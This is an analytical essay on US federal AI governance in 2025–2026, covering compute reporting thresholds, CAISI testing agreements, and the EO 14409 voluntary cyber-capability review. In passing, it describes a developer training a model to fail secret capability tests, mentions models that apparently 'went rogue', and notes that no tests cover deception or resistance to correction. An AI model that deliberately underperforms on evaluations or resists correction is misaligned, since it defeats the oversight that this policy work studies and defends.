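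The public text has no list of banned uses comparable to the one from 2024. It prohibits using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, and it makes commanders and agency heads accountable for following the law. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, accused Trump of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The criticism has some force, because a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law. Parts of the 2024 framework had the same weakness, but its bans on particular uses went further.

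Trump gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems until early September to issue a new governance policy for national security AI, which should match M-25-21 as far as appropriate. If they followed that instruction closely, the policy could keep testing and impact assessments but drop the outright bans. The classified annex could also contain limits that outsiders can't see.

Trump gave the Pentagon the same 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year after that. The 2023 version could have stood for up to ten years, a long time in AI, but annual reviews also give officials more chances to loosen the rules. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, July 2026) argued for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. The new version does not appear to have been made public by early December.

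Parts of NSPM-11 are closer to technical safety research than anything in M-25-21. Agencies must prioritise research on making AI reliable, robust, "steerable" and "controllable". Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor and correct the system. The NSA and the director of national intelligence also had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. This work could help with frontier models generally, but the memorandum requires agencies to publish the methods only "where appropriate".

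### Whether rules for users change what developers do

Agencies buy much of the AI they use, so the rules also affect developers. According to Brookings, contractors had worked on 72% of the fully deployed systems whose 2025 inventory entries explained how they were developed. An agency that has to test a model and describe its data will ask the vendor for help. In M-25-21, OMB also encouraged agencies to document where a vendor's training data came from and to check that the vendor had not trained the model on the test questions.

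Past rules for government buyers have changed commercial products. Under Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, federal agencies must buy technology that people with disabilities can use. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that suppliers found it cheaper to build accessibility into all their products than to maintain separate government versions.

Something similar could happen with AI, but there is little evidence for it. The inventories record whether an agency tested a system, but not whether the vendor changed anything as a result. Also, accessibility was a feature of the product, whereas most of OMB's practices concern how an agency uses AI. An agency can train its staff, add an appeals process and keep a human in charge without asking the developer to alter the model.

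The strictest rules are unlikely to cover the frontier models that agencies use most. In April 2026 the Energy Department reclassified Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact, which exempted them from the minimum practices. That may be reasonable for an office assistant, but the underlying model has the same dangerous capabilities whether an employee uses it to summarise a meeting or to assess a patient. None of the seven practices specifically requires testing whether a model could evade human control or help someone build a weapon. The practices also don't require a developer to protect its model weights or publish a safety policy.

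National security rules can affect developers more directly. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to offer willing companies joint red-teaming exercises, help with vetting staff, intelligence about threats and better security for data centres. One aim is to stop "malicious distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a more advanced one. A company that accepted this help could protect its weights better and offer all its customers better-tested models.

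A government customer can also push a developer to remove safeguards. Trump told national security agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over limits the company wanted on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Developers that want the government's business therefore have a reason to drop their own restrictions on government use, as well as to make their models more secure and reliable.

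## The 2023 order's reporting duty for developers

OMB's rules affect developers mainly through their government customers. In section 4.2 of EO 14110, however, Biden told the commerce secretary to make companies report on their largest training runs, their red-team results and how they protected their model weights, even if they sold nothing to the government. Trump has not put a similar duty on developers in any of his later AI orders.

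### What companies had to report

The duty covered companies developing potential dual-use foundation models, or "demonstrating an intent" to develop them. Under the White House text, they had to keep the government informed about three things:

- current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them
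- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done in response

Biden told NIST to write guidance on the tests. Until that guidance was ready, companies had to report any tests they had run on four subjects: helping non-state actors obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

Until NIST finished its guidance, section 4.2 only required companies to report tests they had already "conducted", so a company that had run none had no results to send. Commentators nonetheless often describe the section as a testing requirement. It also gave Commerce no power to stop a training run or a release. Officials who received an alarming report could ask the company to wait, but they would have needed another law to require it.

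Under a separate duty, anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

### The thresholds

Biden set interim thresholds and told the commerce secretary to replace them and update the new ones regularly. The Commerce Department proposed its own thresholds in September 2024.

| Trigger | Interim limit in EO 14110 | September 2024 proposal |
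|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10^26 operations in training | Same |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing cluster | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data centre, with links over 100 gigabits per second | Capacity above 10^20 operations per second, with links over 300 gigabits per second |

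An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that the training total equals six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software calculates how to adjust the parameter.

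A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would therefore need:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is about a third of the general limit. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would be over it:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

The result depends on what the developer counts. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only those. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion at a time, its total would fall to 6 × 10^24. Chips also often combine a multiplication and an addition in one step. Commerce specified that this step counts as two operations, because counting it as one could halve a developer's total and put the larger model below the limit.

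Biden's officials set the general limit above the amount of computing used to train the models of the day. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train, about 1/318 of the limit, according to *The AI Executive Order*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The same amount of computing used to train a model on genetic sequences would have been about three times the biological limit.

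The biological limit fitted poorly with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens of genetic data, would exceed the limit with about 1.3 × 10^23 operations. But it would have too few parameters, and its training data would be too narrow, to meet the definition. Morrison Foerster, however, assumed that every model above a limit would meet it.

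The cluster limit was roughly in proportion to the general limit of 10^26 operations. A cluster at the limit, running at 40% of its theoretical speed, would take about 29 days to perform that many operations. Such a cluster would need about 50,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the speed Morrison Foerster cites. But that speed is based on "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Commerce proposed to measure capacity without sparsity, which would have doubled the number of chips to about 101,000.

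### From a survey to a proposed rule

Commerce's first step was a compulsory survey, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that also administers export controls, sent on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review quotes the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, as saying that day that companies would have to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model". She was exaggerating, since few if any existing models were above the reporting threshold.

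BIS then proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). It would have worked as follows:

1. Anyone planning a training run or a cluster above the limits within six months would notify BIS by the next quarterly date, in mid-January, April, July or October.
2. BIS would send detailed questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer.
3. The developer would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification.
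4. A developer with nothing new to report would have to confirm that each quarter, and could stop after seven quarters in a row.

A company that planned to start a large run in September would therefore have told BIS by 15 April. The proposal covered universities and individuals as well as companies, but BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the limits at the time. It expected all the reports together to take 5,000 hours a year, which is about two months of one employee's time for each company if there were 15.

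BIS also planned to ask for "other information" on safety, reliability or national security risks. That would have let it ask about dangers nobody had thought of in 2023, but also made the duty harder for companies to predict. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market group, asked BIS to withdraw the proposal, partly because it could endanger companies' proprietary information.

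Little is public about what companies reported. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) confirms that developers had told the department about red-team results, large computing clusters and plans to train powerful models. The department did not name the companies, give the number of reports or mention any action it had taken because of them.

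Some of this secrecy was deliberate. Thea Kendler, the official who signed the proposal, described such surveys as "highly confidential and bespoke" at a July 2024 Senate Banking Committee hearing, published as *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security* (2026). Companies would probably have been less candid if competitors could read their answers. But outsiders can't tell whether the answers were complete or whether any developer changed its safety practice because it had to give them.

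The proposal was still not final in mid-November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents. Trump revoked EO 14110 on 20 January 2025, before the quarterly reports could begin. By then, the duty had produced one known survey and any updates companies sent afterward.

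### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

Biden cited the Defense Production Act as a whole, but Commerce relied on section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code under the heading "Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel". It lets the president demand information and reports from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and inspect that person's records and property, as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" for "the enforcement or the administration" of the Act. In 2003 Congress added that this authority includes "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base".

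Anyone who wilfully refuses to report can face a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford a frontier training run, so the prison term and the government's right to seek a court order matter more.

The government's best argument was that section 4.2 required developers only to provide information, which section 705 gives the government very broad power to collect. Congress has also widened the Act's definition of "national defense", as Nicastro (2024) noted in testimony to a House committee, and it now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. In its proposal, BIS linked each kind of report to defence. Weapons makers and cybersecurity firms were starting to build AI into their products, so officials needed to know which models were available, how reliable they were and whether an enemy could disable them.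 Officials also needed to prepare for adversaries who might use the same models to develop weapons.

Opponents argued that the Act is about production. According to the Utah Attorney General, twenty states told Commerce that the Act lets a president order materials for military defence but not supervise the development of a technology. At a House of Representatives hearing, one member asked what companies' test results had to do with defence production.

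Ashley Mehra made the fullest case against the duty in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025). Mehra argued that the words "enforcement or administration" let the president collect information only for purposes the Act already serves. Those are mostly about securing supplies of critical goods, and AI was not in short supply. Mehra thought the reports would be more useful for designing future regulation than for producing or protecting anything. When a federal appeals court struck down Clinton's order on replacing strikers, it required a close "nexus" between an order and its statute, and Mehra would apply the same test to the reporting duty.

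Mehra also raised the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to have clearly authorized any executive power of great economic or political significance. That argument is weaker, because although BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year may be too low, even ten times as much would be a small burden for some of the world's richest companies. Mehra also faulted the order for relying on vague concerns such as discrimination and job losses, but those come from its opening sections, and the tests listed in section 4.2 deal mostly with weapons, hacking and self-replication.

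The duty's indefinite duration is a better reason for doubt. According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the legal research group LawAI, BIS normally uses section 705 to survey an industry at a particular time, and it had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. LawAI considered the main public objections "legally dubious" but found it unusual to demand reports indefinitely. It also noted that George H. W. Bush had objected to peacetime surveys as an intrusion on business owners when he signed the Act's renewal in 1992.

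No court ruled on whether the reporting duty was lawful. In *AFPF v. Dept of Commerce* (2024), the Americans for Prosperity Foundation sued only to obtain records about section 4.2, and after the order was revoked nobody had a reason to challenge it. The January 2024 survey would probably have survived a challenge, because it closely resembled the industry studies that Congress had approved. Permanent quarterly reports on safety tests would have been more vulnerable, especially if Commerce could not show that it used them for defence planning.

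The Act would be a much weaker basis for making companies submit their models to government testers. In May 2026, when Trump's administration was considering a review system for new models, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) concluded that compelled disclosure of a model did not fit any of the Act's powers. It recommended a voluntary system, which Trump chose in EO 14409 a month later.

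### Compute as a trigger

Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is a useful trigger because developers have to plan it in advance to reserve the chips. A company therefore knows before training starts whether it will exceed 10^26 operations, but it can't be sure what the model will be able to do until it has trained and tested it. A compute threshold also exempts almost all small companies from reporting without requiring anyone to judge how dangerous their models are.

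Compute is only a proxy for danger, and a fixed threshold becomes a worse one over time. Suppose that each year, better algorithms and data halve the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The trillion-parameter model above took 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A year later, another developer could match it with 6 × 10^25 and would not have to report it. Distillation can also give a small model some of a large one's abilities with a fraction of the compute. Lowering the threshold each year would help, but it would also cover more companies and more harmless models.

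Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, makes the total harder to calculate. Each token the model writes takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six more. The 400-billion-parameter model would reach 10^26 after writing and learning from another 20 trillion tokens. BIS included reinforcement learning in its definition of training, but its limit applied to a "training run", and it did not explain whether a developer had to add separate runs together. A developer could have argued that an initial run of 8 × 10^25 operations and a later one of 5 × 10^25 were each below the limit. That argument would have been weaker under Biden's interim limit, which applied to the total operations used to train a model.

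Neither version counted inference, the computing a model uses to answer questions or carry out tasks. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or if many copies work together. The developer might therefore see a dangerous ability only after giving the model a lot of computing for inference, without further training. The duty to report clusters partly filled this gap, because the same chips can usually both train and run models. But the reports would have shown only how much computing an owner had, not what the models running on it could do.

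Morrison Foerster also expected some companies to build models just below the compute limit to avoid sharing sensitive information. That would be a problem if the limit alone decided whether a developer took precautions. It matters less if officials use the limit only to choose whom to question first, and tests of the model's abilities determine what happens next. In EO 14409, Trump dropped the compute limit and relied on the NSA's assessment of a model's cyber capabilities, which avoids these counting problems but gives officials less warning before training.

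### What outlived the order

The order is no longer in force, but California and New York used its general threshold of 10^26 operations in their laws on frontier models. California's lawmakers settled one of the counting problems by including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. These laws do not depend on the Defense Production Act, so the dispute over section 705 does not affect them.

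Commerce also kept its power to demand reports when EO 14110 was revoked, because it holds that power under an older order, EO 13603. Congress last renewed the Defense Production Act until 30 September 2025, but section 705 lasts for two years after the Act lapses, so the power would have continued until September 2027 even without another renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would change how the government uses the Act.

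Trump's officials still see the Act as a way to put pressure on AI companies. According to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened in February 2026 to use it to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. The legal basis for the voluntary framework in EO 14409 is less clear. In August Protect Democracy (2026), a non-profit group, requested Commerce's records on the framework's text, the companies taking part and the legal authority behind it.

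## Government testing of models before release

EO 14110 required developers to report their test results to the government, but it did not give officials access to the models to run their own tests. Developers have provided that access voluntarily. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the office that later became CAISI test their models. In June 2026, Trump added a second voluntary system in EO 14409, which is led by security agencies and covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities.

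### CAISI and its agreements

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration announced it at a British summit in November 2023 and put it inside NIST with an initial budget of $10 million, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, removed "safety" from the name in June 2025. By October 2026, after Trump's order on terminology, the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

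The institute announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It would receive major new models from both companies before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. On 5 May 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

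By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. A model trained to refuse requests for hacking help may score poorly on a hacking test because it refuses, but an attacker who gets around the refusals can still use the ability. Removing the safeguards lets testers measure the ability directly. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

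NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", look for backdoors in foreign systems, and protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The last duty can conflict with testing, because an office that finds a serious fault in an American model may also have to argue against foreign regulation of such models.

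Most of what CAISI publishes is about test methods or Chinese models. In July 2026 it found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and about as good at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, according to NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GPT-5.2 had come out about six months earlier, and Opus 4.6 about four months earlier. CAISI's latest work on methods is a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model. It released the draft for comment in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

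CAISI has published much less about American models. In 2024, the institute and its British counterpart announced a joint pre-release test of a model, but the models named in assessments on NIST's publication list since then all appear to be Chinese. Outsiders can therefore read only a few of the evaluations, and hardly any of those involving a developer's unreleased work.

### From Mythos to a 30-day order

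Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model that month and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Both attackers and defenders can use a model like this to find flaws in software. If banks and power companies get it a few weeks before everyone else, they can fix some of the flaws before attackers know about them.

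Trump's officials were soon considering a system that would give the government "first access" to such models, according to a New York Times report discussed in Lawfare, a legal publication. Lawfare presumed that the officials had models like Mythos in mind. EO 14409 names no model, but its timing and narrow focus on cyber capability support that reading.

In May, spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should do the testing, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). CAISI was in a weak position. In April the White House had removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took details of the three new testing agreements off its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

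Trump had planned to sign an order in May but called it off. Accounts of the draft differ on whether it made testing mandatory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes 90 days of mandatory testing. TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026) cites a New York Times report that companies could have voluntarily shared models 14 to 90 days before release. The voluntary version is more plausible, because Nextgov/FCW also described the planned testing as voluntary and Trump had no obvious statutory power to require it.

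The reasons for the cancellation are also uncertain. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology firm that collected press reports, says that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks lobbied the president against the draft. It also says that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a 14-day window. The White House confirmed neither claim.

Trump signed the final order, which had a 30-day limit, on 2 June without a ceremony. The Wall Street Journal called it a win for the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some officials thought Trump had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

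### How the order is meant to work

In section 3, Trump gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security 60 days to set up the system. The text in the Federal Register provides for the following steps:

1. The three departments develop a classified benchmarking process for models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". They share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
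2. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, as appropriate, other Pentagon officials. A developer can ask about a model that it is still building.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The terms must deal with confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk, which is the danger that someone with permission to use the model will steal or leak it.
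4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to these partners, which may be well before the public gets it. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April. The government's access would begin on 30 January at the earliest, about two months before the public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered five would still comply with the order.

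Developers can decline to provide access to an unreleased model, but the NSA could still test the model after its release, and developers can't refuse designation. Breaking Defense reported that Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that the NSA decides which models to designate "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The order sets no penalty for designation, but customers might hesitate to buy a model that the NSA considers unusually useful to hackers.

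The order also does not specify what should happen if the testers find something alarming. They could warn the developer, suggest a repair or ask for a delay. The developer could refuse, because section 3(c) bars compulsory licensing. Trump could not have imposed licensing without a statute anyway, as Just Security, another legal publication, also argues.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the benchmark as "scaffolding" for a mandatory system. A government that can measure when a model becomes dangerous has done part of the technical work that a future licensing law would require. The clause also limits only how officials read section 3, so they keep their powers under other laws, such as the export controls they used against Anthropic's models ten days after the order.

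### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Early access protects software only if someone fixes the flaws the model finds. In section 2, Trump therefore told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with willing companies, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. The clearinghouse must coordinate searches for vulnerabilities, verify the findings, and set priorities for fixing the flaws and distributing patches.

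Suppose three companies use their models to search the same hospital software and report 5,000 possible flaws between them. Many of the reports would be duplicates or false alarms, and the software's maintainers could not investigate them all at once. The clearinghouse could merge the duplicates, confirm the real flaws, and prioritize a flaw that lets a stranger shut down patient monitors over one that crashes a printer. It could also stop the companies from repeating the same search.

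Small organisations may need help even when a patch exists. Trump told CISA to make cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, easier to obtain for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

A collection of unrepaired vulnerabilities would also be useful to attackers. The Congressional Research Service warned that concentrating threat data and sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. The order does not require the clearinghouse to report how many vulnerabilities it has handled or how quickly companies repaired them, although the clearinghouse could publish those figures without helping attackers.

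### A framework nobody outside can read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials presented the final version to companies the next day. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

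Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for evaluating AI models. Trump's order classified the benchmarking process but not the framework. When asked about this, an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Developers outside the meeting had to decide whether to join without seeing the terms, a problem Semafor had anticipated in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups called for the framework's publication in September, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Federal agencies also faced a lawsuit over the secrecy, according to *Federal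 agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026).

As of mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter to Britain, whose institute also tests American models before release. The White House did not appear to have published the framework by early December.

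The list of participants is also incomplete. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models" but did not name the companies that had joined (Defense One, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). A company that agreed to the arrangement at the White House may not have handed over a model yet.

The government has published no list of models reviewed or designated under the order. The best-documented case came before the framework was finished. OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the government had vetted. The company said it opposed making such vetting a lasting practice but saw cooperation as the best way to reach a wider release, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI's statement is evidence that government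 review changed a release schedule, but not that the testers found a flaw or that OpenAI made the model safer because of them.

### CAISI after the order

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo. Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) praised CAISI's public work on flaws in DeepSeek's models, which helps American businesses avoid unsafe products, and asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible.

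The halt was partial. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment in July and later released work on the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. It has also kept publishing on methods. So the instruction may apply mainly to American models, or the White House may have relaxed it. The government now publishes more about the safety of Chinese models than about the American models that CAISI tests before release.

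CAISI has also lost some independence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in the spring Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI, and that in October the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Kratsios and Cairncross also advise the NSA's director on which models to designate, so they now have influence over both testing systems.

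| | CAISI agreements | EO 14409 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | CAISI, with help from other agencies | Treasury, NSA and CISA; the NSA's director designates models |
| Main risks | Cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber |
| Time of access | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Known participants | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | No official list |
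| What the public can read | Methods and assessments of Chinese models | The order, but not the framework |

### Secrecy and gaming

Officials have good reasons to keep some tests secret. A developer might want a low score, because that would keep its model out of the covered category. If it saw the test, it could train the model to fail those particular tasks while leaving its general hacking ability intact. Published tasks might also give attackers ideas, and an AI agent with internet access could cheat by looking up the answers.

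None of these reasons requires a secret threshold. Export-control rules have long included public limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials kept their methods of assessment classified. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes the same approach for AI. The government could announce, for example, that it will review any model that can break into a well-defended network without human help, but keep the test network secret. A published threshold would be less precise than a key length, and some developers might aim just below it, but all developers would have a better idea of whether to expect a review.

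The case for keeping the framework secret is even weaker. Its terms on confidentiality, the timing of access and the choice of partners contain no test answers, so a developer could not use them to disguise what a model can do. Publishing the terms would also let small companies compare them with those of the large companies that commented on the draft.

Secrecy about partners also has commercial consequences. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with early access in August, chosen without published criteria. A security company among them can build products around a new model weeks before its rivals. Some selection is unavoidable, because sending a dangerous model to everyone would defeat the purpose of testing it before release, but the government could publish the criteria without naming every partner.

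De Mooy also wants written reasons for each decision, a right of appeal, annual statistics and a rule letting developers release a model when the review period ends unless officials invoke a specific legal power. This rule would stop a voluntary review from becoming an indefinite delay. It would also put more pressure on testers who found a serious problem on day 29, and they might need a short extension with a fixed end date. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues that the country should not rely entirely on "institutional faith" where the stakes of AI are high.

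### A spy agency or a standards agency

The NSA is well qualified to judge whether a model is good at hacking because its staff know how foreign governments break into networks and can compare the model with tools that the public never sees. CAISI can run tests in classified settings, but it would depend on other agencies for much of that knowledge. It is also smaller than Britain's institute, which has almost six times its funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer.

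The NSA's other work gives it a conflict of interest. It collects intelligence partly by exploiting flaws in foreign systems, so it can benefit from learning about a flaw before anyone repairs it. But it also helps run the clearinghouse, which is supposed to get flaws repaired quickly. In NSPM-11, Trump also told national security agencies to adopt advanced models faster, which makes the NSA a potential customer of the companies whose models it assesses. None of this proves that the NSA would hold back a warning, but outsiders have no published record they could use to check.

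The advantage of a standards agency like CAISI is that researchers can check its methods for mistakes and companies can use them before approaching the government. Budd argued for using both agencies, with the NSA contributing its cyber expertise and CAISI supporting researchers outside government. That seems sensible, because neither can easily replace the other. But the order gives CAISI only a consulting role, through NIST's director. Its White House managers would also need to let it publish conclusions that embarrass an American company or the administration.

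### What a cyber test misses

Trump chose a risk that officials can measure relatively well. A tester can build a copy of a company's network, let a model attack it and see how far the model gets. Testing whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon is harder, because nobody can safely carry out the final step. The narrower focus also made the framework quicker to design and gave banks and utilities an immediate reason to support it.

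A developer whose model gives excellent advice on growing a pathogen but has only modest hacking skills would have no reason to use the framework. CAISI might still test the model under its own agreement, but no rule requires the developer to wait for the results. The order also includes no test for whether a model deceives its users or resists correction. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a shift from AI safety, such as making a model's behaviour fit human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack.

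Another gap is that access is tied to a planned release, yet a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before then, such as to write code or conduct AI research. Recent incidents suggest that this period matters. SiliconANGLE linked the August meeting to cases in which advanced models had apparently gone rogue, and CAISI has since published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. These practices could help developers that choose to follow them, but the framework gives the NSA no routine access to a model that its developer never plans to release.

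Testing one model at a time can also miss what several can do together. De Mooy gives the example of agents that share information, use outside tools and pass tasks to one another. A model that fails to break into a network alone might succeed as part of a team in which one agent searches for flaws, another writes the attack and a third checks the result. The NSA could include such teams in its benchmark, and perhaps already does. Developers and customers would need to know if it does, because the capability would then depend on the model's tools and permissions as well as on the model itself.

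## How contracts and export controls put force behind voluntary terms

EO 14409 lets a developer refuse to give the government early access to a model. But the government can stop buying from that developer, and the Commerce Department can restrict who uses its models. Trump's officials did both to Anthropic in 2026. Neither dispute began with a refusal to let the government test a model, but other developers could see what the administration might do to a company that disagreed with it.

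### Three routes from voluntary to required

The order rules out compulsory licensing, but Tillipman argues that federal purchasing could make the voluntary framework compulsory anyway. There are three routes, from the most formal to the least:

1. Congress passes a purchasing law, as it did for accessible technology in Section 508. It has passed no such law for frontier models.
2. The president signs an order, and officials turn it into general purchasing rules. They can use OMB memoranda, changes to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (the main rulebook for federal contracts), or interim guidance that takes effect before the rulebook changes.
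3. An agency adds terms to its own contracts. It can favour bidders that take part in the framework without any government-wide rule, and its main contractors can demand the same of their suppliers.

Two cybersecurity programmes followed the second route. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) began as OMB guidance on how agencies should approve cloud services. Cloud companies soon needed FedRAMP approval in practice to sell to agencies, and Congress later wrote the programme into law. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) grew out of a 2010 executive order on sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon can now require companies to hold a particular level of certification before they win contracts involving such information, although contractors' objections narrowed CMMC and delayed it for years.

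Both precedents differ from the frontier model framework. A cloud company could read FedRAMP's requirements before deciding whether to seek approval. Both programmes also protect the government's own data, which any buyer has an obvious reason to do, whereas testing a model before its public release is less closely tied to any one contract.

An agency can make participation in a voluntary government review a minimum condition for bidding, or it can give participants extra points. Suppose it scores bids for a network defence tool out of 100 and reserves 10 points for models that have been through the review. One bidder earns 82 points for everything else and gets the 10, for a total of 92. Its rival earns 87 but skipped the review, so it loses by five points. Nobody required the rival to take part, but it will probably do so next time. If most bidders respond the same way, the agency can later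 make participation a minimum condition with little resistance.

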